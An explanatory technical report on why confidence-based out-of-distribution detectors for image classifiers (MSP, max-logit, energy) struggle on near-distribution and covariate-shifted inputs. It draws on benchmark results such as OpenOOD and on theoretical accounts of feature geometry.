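# Why confidence-based detectors fail on near-distribution and covariate-shifted inputs

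## What is a confidence-based detector, and what kinds of unfamiliar input does it meet?

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list, even when none of the classes fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying pictures unlike those the classifier learned from, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie instead of naming a dish.

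Confidence-based detectors measure how strongly a classifier favours its top answer, using numbers the classifier already computes. They need no second model and take less compute than other kinds of detector.

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs of dogs, cats and horses, and in use it receives three unfamiliar pictures. The first shows a truck. The second shows a fox, which was not in the training data but has fur, four legs and pointed ears. The third shows a dog, blurred because the camera moved. The classifier will output "dog", "cat" or "horse" for each picture. None of these labels is correct for the truck or the fox. The blurred picture does have a correct label, "dog", but the classifier may not output it.

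### From picture to score

A neural network works in layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, the *features*, which describe the picture in terms that help to tell the training classes apart. For each known class the network also holds a list of weights. It multiplies each feature by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is that class's *logit*:

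zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h stands for the features, wₖ for the weights of class k and bₖ for the constant. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Most of this report concerns three scores:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): the largest pₖ
- Max-logit: the largest zₖ
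- Energy: log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In each case a higher score is supposed to mean a more familiar picture. The detector accepts a picture x if its score s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and flags it otherwise.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. The name comes from physics, where likely states have low energy, so they define energy with a minus sign and reverse the sign before applying the threshold. They set the threshold using only familiar pictures, choosing a value that lets a high fraction of them pass. This is sensible because nobody can collect a sample of everything unfamiliar in advance.

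The scores can disagree. The logits below are invented, for the dog, cat and horse classifier:

| Logits (dog, cat, horse) | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 6 | 0.94 | 10 | 10.07 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.69 |

The first two rows have the same MSP because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 6 from every logit in the first row gives the second row, and the top probability in both is 1 / (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴). An MSP detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts both pictures, while a max-logit detector with a threshold of 7 accepts the first and flags the second.

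Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the max-logit minus the energy. Both the max-logit and the energy tend to be higher for familiar pictures, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share. Their example compares a real picture from the classifier's own dataset with a real picture of a house number. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were 11.19 and 7.11. This single pair shows that the cancellation can matter, but not how often it does.

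The third row shows the opposite problem. The dog and cat logits are equally high, so the probability splits and MSP falls to a half, although nothing suggests that the animal is new. This is *label uncertainty*, which is doubt about which known class fits rather than whether any does. A classifier with a thousand classes, many of them similar, will often spread its probability over several and give an ordinary picture a low MSP. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the max-logit score for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Energy behaves much like max-logit here. It is never lower than max-logit and exceeds it by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, about 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

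Softmax also has no entry for "none of these". *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes its output as a conditional probability, the probability of each class given that the picture is familiar, meaning that it comes from the training distribution. Suppose a picture has a 0.1 chance of being familiar and a 0.09 chance of being both familiar and a dog. The conditional probability of "dog" is then 0.09 / 0.1, or 0.9, so a correctly computed softmax can give a confident label to a picture that has a 90% chance of being unfamiliar.

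### Change of class and change of appearance

The fox and the blurred dog are unfamiliar in different ways. The blurred dog is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of pictures changes but the class that goes with any given picture does not. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), P(X) differs between training and test but P(Y|X) stays fixed, where X is the picture and Y is its class. A new drawing style or a different hospital scanner would also count. The fox is an example of *semantic shift*, in which the class itself is new. Hsu and colleagues define it as a shift where the training and test data have no classes in common.

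Covariate shift can occur without a change of class, but a new class nearly always changes how the pictures look, since foxes do not look exactly like dogs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) handles this by splitting what determines a picture into a semantic part and a covariate part, with the label depending only on the semantic part. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) likewise treats the two shifts as independent axes. For a system with no bicycle or fox class, a bicycle is a semantic shift, nightfall causes a covariate shift, and a fox photographed at night involves both.

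These definitions depend heavily on the list of class names. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a classifier with two classes, dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. If so, a cat counts as a new class because it isn't on the list, even though it is only an unusual-looking example of the animal category the classifier learned.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers both shifts, which causes much confusion. The blurred dog is OOD if the distribution is over images, but in-distribution (ID) if it is over classes. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag it.

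### The datasets, and what "near" and "far" mean in practice

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections:

- **CIFAR-10** holds 60,000 colour pictures, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes (six animals and four kinds of vehicle).
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number and size of pictures, drawn from the same parent collection, in 100 other classes that include fox, leopard and wolf.
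- **ImageNet-1K** has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which differ only in detail.
- **ImageNet-C** applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, included four kinds of blur along with noise, weather and compression.
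- **ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

The last two keep the class but change its appearance, so they test covariate shift. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet's original annotators were instructed to collect only photographs, so the network had little chance to learn from drawings.

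CIFAR-100, by contrast, presents a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with new classes in images that look much the same. For example, Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither the "automobile" nor the "truck" class of CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a class for them. Pickups are therefore an unseen class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but they resemble both of these known classes.

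Input is *near-distribution*, or near-OOD, when it comes from an unseen class that resembles the known ones. It is *far-distribution*, or far-OOD, when its class differs plainly from them in content and appearance. Detectors do worse on near-OOD input. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared benchmark for detection methods, separates the two by type of shift. Its near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, while its far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small object photographs, and the far-OOD datasets include handwritten digits, textures and scenery.

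The fox is clearly near by this rule. The truck is harder to place because its content is very different from any animal, but a photograph of a truck still has more in common with a photograph of a horse than a handwritten 7 does. "Near" can also have a broader meaning in published tables than in everyday use. In OpenOOD, for example, even apples and bottles count as near to CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts the unfamiliar datasets into "near" and "far" by how badly existing detectors did on them, because with a thousand varied classes almost any image resembles some class. The near sets are the two harder ones, SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are the three easier ones, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Sorting by difficulty guarantees some gap in detection performance between near and far on ImageNet. The CIFAR gap is better evidence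 that resemblance makes detection hard, because the CIFAR grouping is based on what the pictures show.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

AUROC and FPR95 are the two recurring measures of how well a detector works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of unfamiliar pictures the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so a lower value is better.

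A detector can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still miss almost a third of the unfamiliar inputs. For example, 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar pictures make 400 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture. Suppose 18 of the familiar pictures score higher than every unfamiliar one, the nineteenth scores higher than 14 of them, and the twentieth scores higher than 12. Then 360 + 14 + 12 = 386 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 386/400, or 96.5%. Accepting 95% of the familiar pictures means accepting 19 of the 20, so the threshold is the nineteenth picture's score. Six unfamiliar pictures score above it and are wrongly accepted, so the FPR95 is 6/20, or 30%.

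Some papers reverse FPR95. They set the threshold to flag 95% of the *unfamiliar* pictures, then count the familiar ones flagged by mistake. In the example, that threshold flags 19 unfamiliar pictures and two familiar ones, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 10% instead of 30%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without notice. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar pictures as the positive class, so their figures use the reversed version.

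The choice matters in practice because a system in use needs one threshold for all its inputs, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) stress in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. The reversed version sets a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, which no working system could do. They tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input picture, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with one threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. ODIN missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% of a set of scene photographs and 50.9% of a set of house numbers, although its AUROC on the house numbers was still 89.9%.

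### The 2016 baseline

The use of maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a standard detector dates back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used MSP to detect both ordinary test images that a classifier had mislabelled and images from outside the training distribution. They offered it as a simple baseline for other methods to beat.

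MSP did both jobs fairly well. On CIFAR-10, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 pictures from scene photographs with an AUROC of 95%. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier made four times as many errors, the figures were 87% and 91%. With a classifier of handwritten digits, MSP reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against letters in assorted typefaces, a set that OpenOOD later listed as near-distribution. Since one score serves both purposes, an engineer cannot tell from a low value which of the two problems has occurred.

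Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against treating the top softmax probability as a literal measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%. Detection still worked, with an AUROC of 90%, because the detector relied on how images ranked against one another, and real digits usually scored even higher than noise. They attributed the high probabilities to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability, and concluded that softmax probability has "a poor direct correspondence to confidence".

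## Why do softmax and logit scores work on far-away datasets at all?

Image classifiers usually learn by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss, which for each training picture is −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. Minimising it raises confidence in the correct class on training pictures, but the loss doesn't depend on the classifier's output for any other picture. A dog, cat and horse classifier could label every truck "horse" with 99.99% confidence without increasing its training loss.

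Softmax confidence separates unrelated datasets fairly well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reviewed published results and found AUROCs between 75% and 99%. Methods designed to measure uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Low confidence on unfamiliar images must therefore be a side effect of learning to tell the known classes apart.

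### Scaling an input up

An earlier theorem about ReLU networks makes this side effect more surprising. These networks, which include many standard image classifiers, are built from units that output zero for negative numbers and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

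The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into finitely many convex regions, each with its own linear formula. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. If we multiply an input x by an increasing number α, the point αx moves in a straight line away from zero, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin.

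Suppose the dog, cat and horse logits are 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α. The probability of "dog" is 0.37 when α is 1, 0.67 when α is 10 and 0.99995 when α is 100. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network. If all the logits are divided by a constant, as in ODIN, α only has to be larger to reach the same probability. The max-logit and energy scores are no safer, since both grow without limit unless every logit stays constant or falls along the line.

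The theorem's guarantee of high confidence does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but high confidence can still occur. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then clipped the values back to the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about 88% of the values at full brightness, so the picture is nearly white with scattered specks. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped pictures.

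Ordinary datasets don't contain such pictures, however. Pearce and colleagues use "far" to mean unrelated image collections with normal pixel values. They attribute the success of softmax confidence on these collections to how the last layer arranges the classes and to the features that unrelated pictures produce.

### How the last layer arranges the classes

The weights wₖ for each class can be pictured as an arrow in the space of features. If the constant bₖ is zero, the class's logit is

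zₖ = |wₖ| · r · cos θₖ

where |wₖ| is the length of the arrow, r is the length of the feature vector h, and θₖ is the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A logit is therefore high when the features are long and point towards the class.

Training lowers the loss by raising the correct logit relative to the others, which favours placing the classes as far apart as possible. Pearce and colleagues show that, when features have a fixed length and large weights are penalised, the loss is lowest when all the class vectors have the same length and the angle between every pair is the same. The features of each class then form a tight cluster around its vector. With K classes, the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(K−1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

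Real networks come reasonably close to this. In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the class vectors had similar lengths, the constants were small, and the angles were roughly equal. Networks with many classes matched less closely, because related classes such as dog breeds share features and their vectors lie closer together.

This arrangement leaves a lot of space between the clusters. The decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest logit, run through that space, and MSP is low near them. Pearce and colleagues define the *valid OOD region* as the set of features for which the classifier is less confident than it is on nearly all the training data, for example 95% of it. An MSP detector flags an unfamiliar picture only if the picture's features land in this region. With three evenly spaced classes in two dimensions, the region is shaped like a Y, with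 one arm along each boundary. Even spacing makes the region larger, so unfamiliar pictures are more likely to land in it.

To test whether the arrangement of the class vectors matters, they trained a small network on three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST. They froze the vectors in several arrangements and trained only the rest of the network. The unfamiliar pictures were small greyscale images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy on the digits, but AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or learned freely.

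One of the poor arrangements was a "sandwich", in which two class vectors point in opposite directions and the third lies midway between them. In the paper's example, the three vectors are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Features at (1, 0) match the second class perfectly and give an MSP of 0.665. Features at (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length and match that class less well, yet their MSP is 0.700. MSP rises because turning the features downwards moves them away from the third class faster than from the second, and no class vector points that way. Pearce and colleagues prove that when the vectors are evenly spread, a worse match always lowers MSP with two or three classes, and approximately so with very many.

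The experiment is good evidence that the arrangement affects detection, because AUROC changed while accuracy barely did. But it is very small, with only three digits and one unfamiliar dataset.

### The network as a filter

Detection also depends on what the earlier layers do to an unfamiliar picture. Even with a good arrangement, a network could map every truck onto the horse vector. Pearce and colleagues give an example with two-number inputs where the classes are well spaced but distant inputs still receive high confidence.

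Most of these layers compare small patches of their input with learned patterns and give the largest output where a patch matches. Early layers detect generic patterns such as edges, while later ones detect patterns that separate the training classes. In the dog, cat and horse classifier, the later layers might respond to muzzles, manes and ears. A truck has none of these, so most responses will be weak. Part of the truck may resemble an ear, but it will rarely appear with the other patterns that accompany ears in the training data. The truck's feature vector will therefore tend to be short and point in an unusual direction.

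Pearce and colleagues measured feature length and the cosine to the nearest class vector in ResNet-18 networks trained on several image datasets. Both tended to be lower for unrelated datasets than for the training distribution.

They also tried a much broader set of unfamiliar inputs. They shrank the MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel either black or white, and trained a network on the result. They then generated 2²⁷ (about 134 million) of the 2⁸¹ possible pictures at random and looked at the five that the network most confidently classified as each digit. These were noisy but contained recognisable traces of that digit, as one would expect if the network filters for digit-like patterns. They judged this by eye and only for the most confident examples, so the test does not measure how often random pictures pass as familiar.

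Deeper networks seem to be better at filtering out unrelated images. When Pearce and colleagues added layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, accuracy soon levelled off but AUROC kept improving. They suggest that deeper layers respond to larger and more complete patterns, which an unrelated image is less likely to contain by chance.

On this account, a low score means that familiar patterns are missing, and the detector doesn't test for new ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly criticizes logit-based methods for testing whether a prediction is unconfident when the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs.

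### A simplified formula for confidence

Pearce and colleagues combine the two parts of their explanation in one formula. It assumes that the class vectors are evenly spread, with equal lengths and no constants. Let r be the feature length and c the cosine to the nearest class vector. If the class vectors have length 1, the largest logit is rc. The second assumption is that the features have a cosine of −1/(K−1) to every other class vector, which is what a typical training picture would have. The other K−1 logits are then all equal to −r/(K−1), and softmax gives

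MSP = exp(rc) / [exp(rc) + (K−1) exp(−r/(K−1))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rc) gives

MSP = 1 / [1 + (K−1) exp(−r(1/(K−1) + c))]

Confidence falls when the features become shorter or when they match the nearest class less well. The table shows the result for ten classes, together with the max-logit and energy scores under the same assumptions:

| Feature length r | Cosine c | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
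|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 9.0 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 5.02 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 2.58 |

The first row could be a familiar picture and the last an unrelated one. For the last row, the exponent is −4 × (1/9 + 0.5), or −2.44. Its exponential is 0.087, so MSP is 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.087), or about 0.56. In the second row, the cosine is only 0.5, but MSP is still 0.98 because a large length can make up for a poor match. The max-logit reflects the poor match more clearly, dropping from 9 in the first row to 5 in the second.

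Hein and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by α also multiplies the features by α. As α increases, r grows while c stays fixed, because the features keep the same direction, so MSP approaches 1. Unrelated photographs usually differ from the training images in content, not just in overall brightness, so r does not have to grow.

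The formula is a rough approximation. Real class vectors don't have length 1, which changes the values but not the order in which the formula ranks pictures. The assumption about the other classes is also inexact. The cosines to evenly spread class vectors must add up to zero, so if the nearest has a cosine of 0.5, the other nine average −0.056, not −0.111, and the true MSP in the last row would be at most 0.51. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some accuracy to make the formula easy to interpret.

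### Why the features get shorter

The filter account informally attributes short features to learned patterns that fail to match the input. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) traced the process through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rotated the MNIST digits and added noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs by increasing amounts. The signal in the later layers weakened as the change grew.

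They attribute this to the weights. A trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input, and the features of training pictures lie mostly along those directions. The features of the altered pictures lay partly outside them, so the layer's output was weaker. Each further layer weakened the signal again, which fits Pearce and colleagues' finding that detection improves with depth.

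When little of the signal is left, the output depends mainly on the constants that the network adds at each layer. Kang and colleagues found that these constants alone produce an output close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class its share of the training data, which is 10% per class in CIFAR-10. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions moved closer to this guess as inputs became less like the training data, except for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the network.

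Kang and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified two-class ReLU network without bias terms, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent. If the network is deep and wide enough, each layer comes close to responding to a single direction. If an input's features at any one layer have little in common with that layer's direction, the network's output will be small. They hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs have such features, and their measurements support this, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem also covers only inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict Hein and colleagues' result about scaling inputs without limit.

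Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, which can also produce short features. A rotated 6 can have them, for example, so short features don't necessarily indicate a new class.

More recent detection papers rely on the same pattern. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that training makes a classifier respond strongly to familiar images, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce weaker, more uniform activations. *BootOOD* (2025) imitates unfamiliar inputs by blending training examples. A blend's feature vector is shorter than normal and points between the classes, so both r and c fall.

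*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the trace of the feature Hessian, a measure of curvature at a picture's features, tends to be larger for unfamiliar pictures. The proof relies on simplified assumptions about how their features differ from those of familiar ones. The result supports curvature as another possible score but does little to explain why confidence falls, because the argument starts from the premise that unfamiliar pictures lie in low-confidence regions.

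### Far-away inputs that still score as familiar

This mechanism doesn't guarantee that a picture will score as less familiar the less it resembles the training data. Hein and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers on smoothed random noise, which looks like soft blobs. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average top probability of 82.5% on the noise and 94.9% on real test pictures. MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 82.7%, slightly worse than the 85.6% it achieved against CIFAR-100, whose pictures are far more like those in CIFAR-10. The AUROC against noise was only 67.2% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 but 99.8% for one trained on MNIST, so how well MSP detects the noise depends heavily on the classification task.

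They also altered each noise picture to raise the classifier's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range. The resulting pictures still looked like noise to a person, but the CIFAR-10 classifier gave them an average top probability of 100% to three decimal places, and its AUROC fell to 3.5%, far worse than guessing. This shows that many meaningless images get high confidence scores, even if an unrelated dataset rarely includes them.

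Confidence scores can fail on far-away data even when nobody has searched for inputs that fool the network. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, then showed it handwritten digits. The network consistently classified the digits as ankle boots with high confidence. Digits and boots look nothing alike to a person, but the network had mapped them to the same features. Pearce and colleagues found that this feature overlap was a larger cause of missed detections than extreme feature values.

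Detectors can also fail on very simple images. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes 17 tests, each with 400 simple artificial images that any good ImageNet detector should flag. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some detectors flagged most of the single-colour images but failed completely on black ones. The black images differ from one another only in size and file format, so a detector is likely to accept nearly all of them or nearly none. A covered lens or a broken camera could easily produce a black image.

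Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that this is a general weakness. They describe a "Simplicity Paradox", in which leading detectors handle subtle differences in content well but do badly on visually simple inputs such as digits, textures and noise. Their results for confidence-based scores are more mixed. The table shows AUROC for three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The last column is for a detector that measures how far a picture's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set.

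| Unfamiliar set | Network | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | WideResNet-28-10 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| MNIST digits | ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 96.9% | 87.9% |
| MNIST digits | DenseNet-101 | 76.5% | 88.6% | 98.6% |
| Textures | WideResNet-28-10 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| Textures | ResNet-18 | 74.1% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Textures | DenseNet-101 | 71.4% | 71.0% | 93.7% |

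On the WideResNet, MSP and energy detected the digits almost perfectly, while the nearest-neighbour detector did much worse. Peng and colleagues' main example of the paradox comes from this network. The nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 31.3% on the digits, which their method reduced to 2.3%, but the energy score's FPR95 was already 0.01%. On DenseNet-101 the order was reversed, and MSP had an FPR95 of 82.9%. So the same digits can be very easy or very hard for a confidence-based score to detect, depending on the network, even when the training data is the same.

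MSP and energy both did poorly on textures with all three networks. They also did poorly on house numbers with the WideResNet, where each had an AUROC of 71.4%. Textures and house numbers are standard far-distribution datasets, so a detector can do poorly on far inputs even when the test classes don't resemble the training classes.

Peng and colleagues attribute the paradox to training, which concentrates the features' variation in the directions that separate the classes. In the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, these main directions carried about 490 times as much variation as all the others combined. A simple picture may differ from the training data mostly in those other directions, where even an unusual value adds little to the total distance. Peng and colleagues measure the two sets of directions separately so that the smaller differences count.

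A logit depends only on the part of the feature vector that lies along the class vectors, so a change at right angles to all of them leaves every logit unchanged. MSP, max-logit and energy are computed from the logits alone, so such a change doesn't affect them. The nearest-neighbour detector still uses some information from those directions, which may be why it did better on textures.

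## How much worse are the scores when the unseen class resembles a known one?

Confidence-based scores usually do worse on unseen classes that resemble known ones. For a standard ImageNet classifier, MSP has an AUROC of 76% on near-distribution pictures and 85% on far ones. The difference is much smaller for CIFAR-10 and is reversed for CIFAR-100. The difference also depends on which pictures researchers count as near.

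### The OpenOOD results

The most widely used figures come from OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. They tested about 40 detection methods on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For ImageNet-1K they used a pretrained ResNet-50. For each of the other datasets they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, three times and averaged the results.

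For CIFAR-100, the near sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, the same as for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes because they overlapped with the known classes.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets in each group. The Relative Mahalanobis detector uses a picture's features instead of confidence. It compares their distance from the nearest known class with their distance from the training data as a whole.

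| Training data | Classifier accuracy | MSP near / far | Energy near / far | Relative Mahalanobis near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 88.0 / 90.7 | 87.6 / 91.2 | 89.8 / 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 80.2 / 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.4% | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 82.6 / 88.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.2% | 76.0 / 85.2 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 77.0 / 86.4 |

On ImageNet-1K, a near-distribution picture gets a higher MSP than a familiar one in about a quarter of pairs. The near AUROC for MSP is higher on datasets where the classifier is more accurate, though four datasets are too few to establish a rule. The pattern makes sense because a less accurate classifier also gives low confidence to many familiar pictures.

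The CIFAR-100 result shows that near sets can be easier than far ones. MSP scored 2.5 points higher on the near sets, and the results varied by less than half a point between training runs. Relative Mahalanobis had almost the same near AUROC as MSP but scored 5 points higher on the far sets. The reversal therefore comes from MSP doing badly on far pictures rather than unusually well on near ones. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' figures for textures, where MSP reached only 71% to 74% on networks trained on CIFAR-100.

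One possible explanation is that the far sets are not very far from CIFAR-100. Its classes include forest, mountain, sea, house and road, so scene photographs resemble several of them even without the overlapping pictures. CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Later scores improved mostly on far pictures

On ImageNet-1K, newer detectors have improved far-distribution results much more than near-distribution ones. Replacing MSP with energy raises the far AUROC by 4 points and leaves the near AUROC almost unchanged. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, reaches 93.7% on far pictures and 77.4% on near ones. ASH, which sets many features to zero and adjusts the rest, reaches 95.7% and 78.2%.

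Replacing MSP with ASH reduces the share of far pairs in the wrong order by about 70%, from 14.8% to 4.3%. For near pairs, the share falls by 9%, from 24.0% to 21.8%.

The other datasets don't all follow this pattern. On ImageNet-200, ASH beats MSP by 3.8 points on far pictures but is 1.0 point worse on near ones. On CIFAR-10, ASH is more than 12 points worse than MSP on both kinds. A nearest-neighbour detector beats MSP on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points on near pictures and 2.2 on far ones.

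Zhang and colleagues suggest that the near results lag partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far datasets. OpenOOD's tuning could also contribute, because for ImageNet the benchmark chooses the settings of ReAct and ASH using held-out pictures from OpenImage-O, one of the far sets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, checked whether choosing a single setting this way inflates the results of a distance-based detector. They found no inflation on average across the test sets, although an average could hide a small advantage for far pictures.

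The gap remains in 2026. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on the same ResNet-50 and on two *vision transformers*, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another. The last column below gives the highest near AUROC and the highest far AUROC among the 18 detectors. The two scores may come from different detectors.

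| Network | MSP near / far | Max-logit near / far | Energy near / far | Highest near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 80.1 / 93.3 |
| Swin-T | 76.8 / 86.3 | 75.7 / 84.8 | 73.2 / 81.3 | 79.7 / 93.7 |

In every pair of figures in the table, the near score is lower than the far score. On the transformers, energy is no longer better than MSP on far pictures, and on ViT-B/16 it is 11 points worse than MSP on near pictures. ASH does even worse on ViT-B/16, with an AUROC of 53.2% on near pictures and 51.6% on far ones, barely better than guessing. An engineer therefore can't assume that the best scoring method for one network will work on another.

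Shin and Kim's explanation of the gap fits Pearce and colleagues' account of the network as a filter. Far pictures mostly lack the features typical of the class the network assigns them, but near pictures activate those features almost as strongly as familiar pictures do.

Detectors built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, also do worse when the unseen classes resemble known ones. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 96.7% on textures, but 84.2% and 80.2% on two datasets of near classes, NINCO and SSB-hard (from the Semantic Shift Benchmark).

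### Defining "near" without looking at the scores

Because Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty, their figures can't tell us how much of the gap resemblance causes.

Groups based on difficulty can also go out of date as networks change. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight networks and reported the best result for each network and dataset. On six of the eight networks, the best AUROC was higher for NINCO, a near set, than for Textures, a far one. By FPR95, NINCO was easier than Textures on only three. SSB-hard had a lower AUROC than all three far sets on every network.

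To avoid the circularity, researchers need to choose the near classes before measuring any detector. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this using existing hierarchies of class names. From each of CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups of five classes, they randomly chose two classes for training and kept the other three as near-distribution classes. The group "medium-sized mammals", for example, contains fox, porcupine, possum, raccoon and skunk. For ImageNet, they trained on 200 classes and chose another 200 as near classes, each sharing a parent category with at least one training class. From their far sets, they removed any class that matched a known class or was close to one in the hierarchy.

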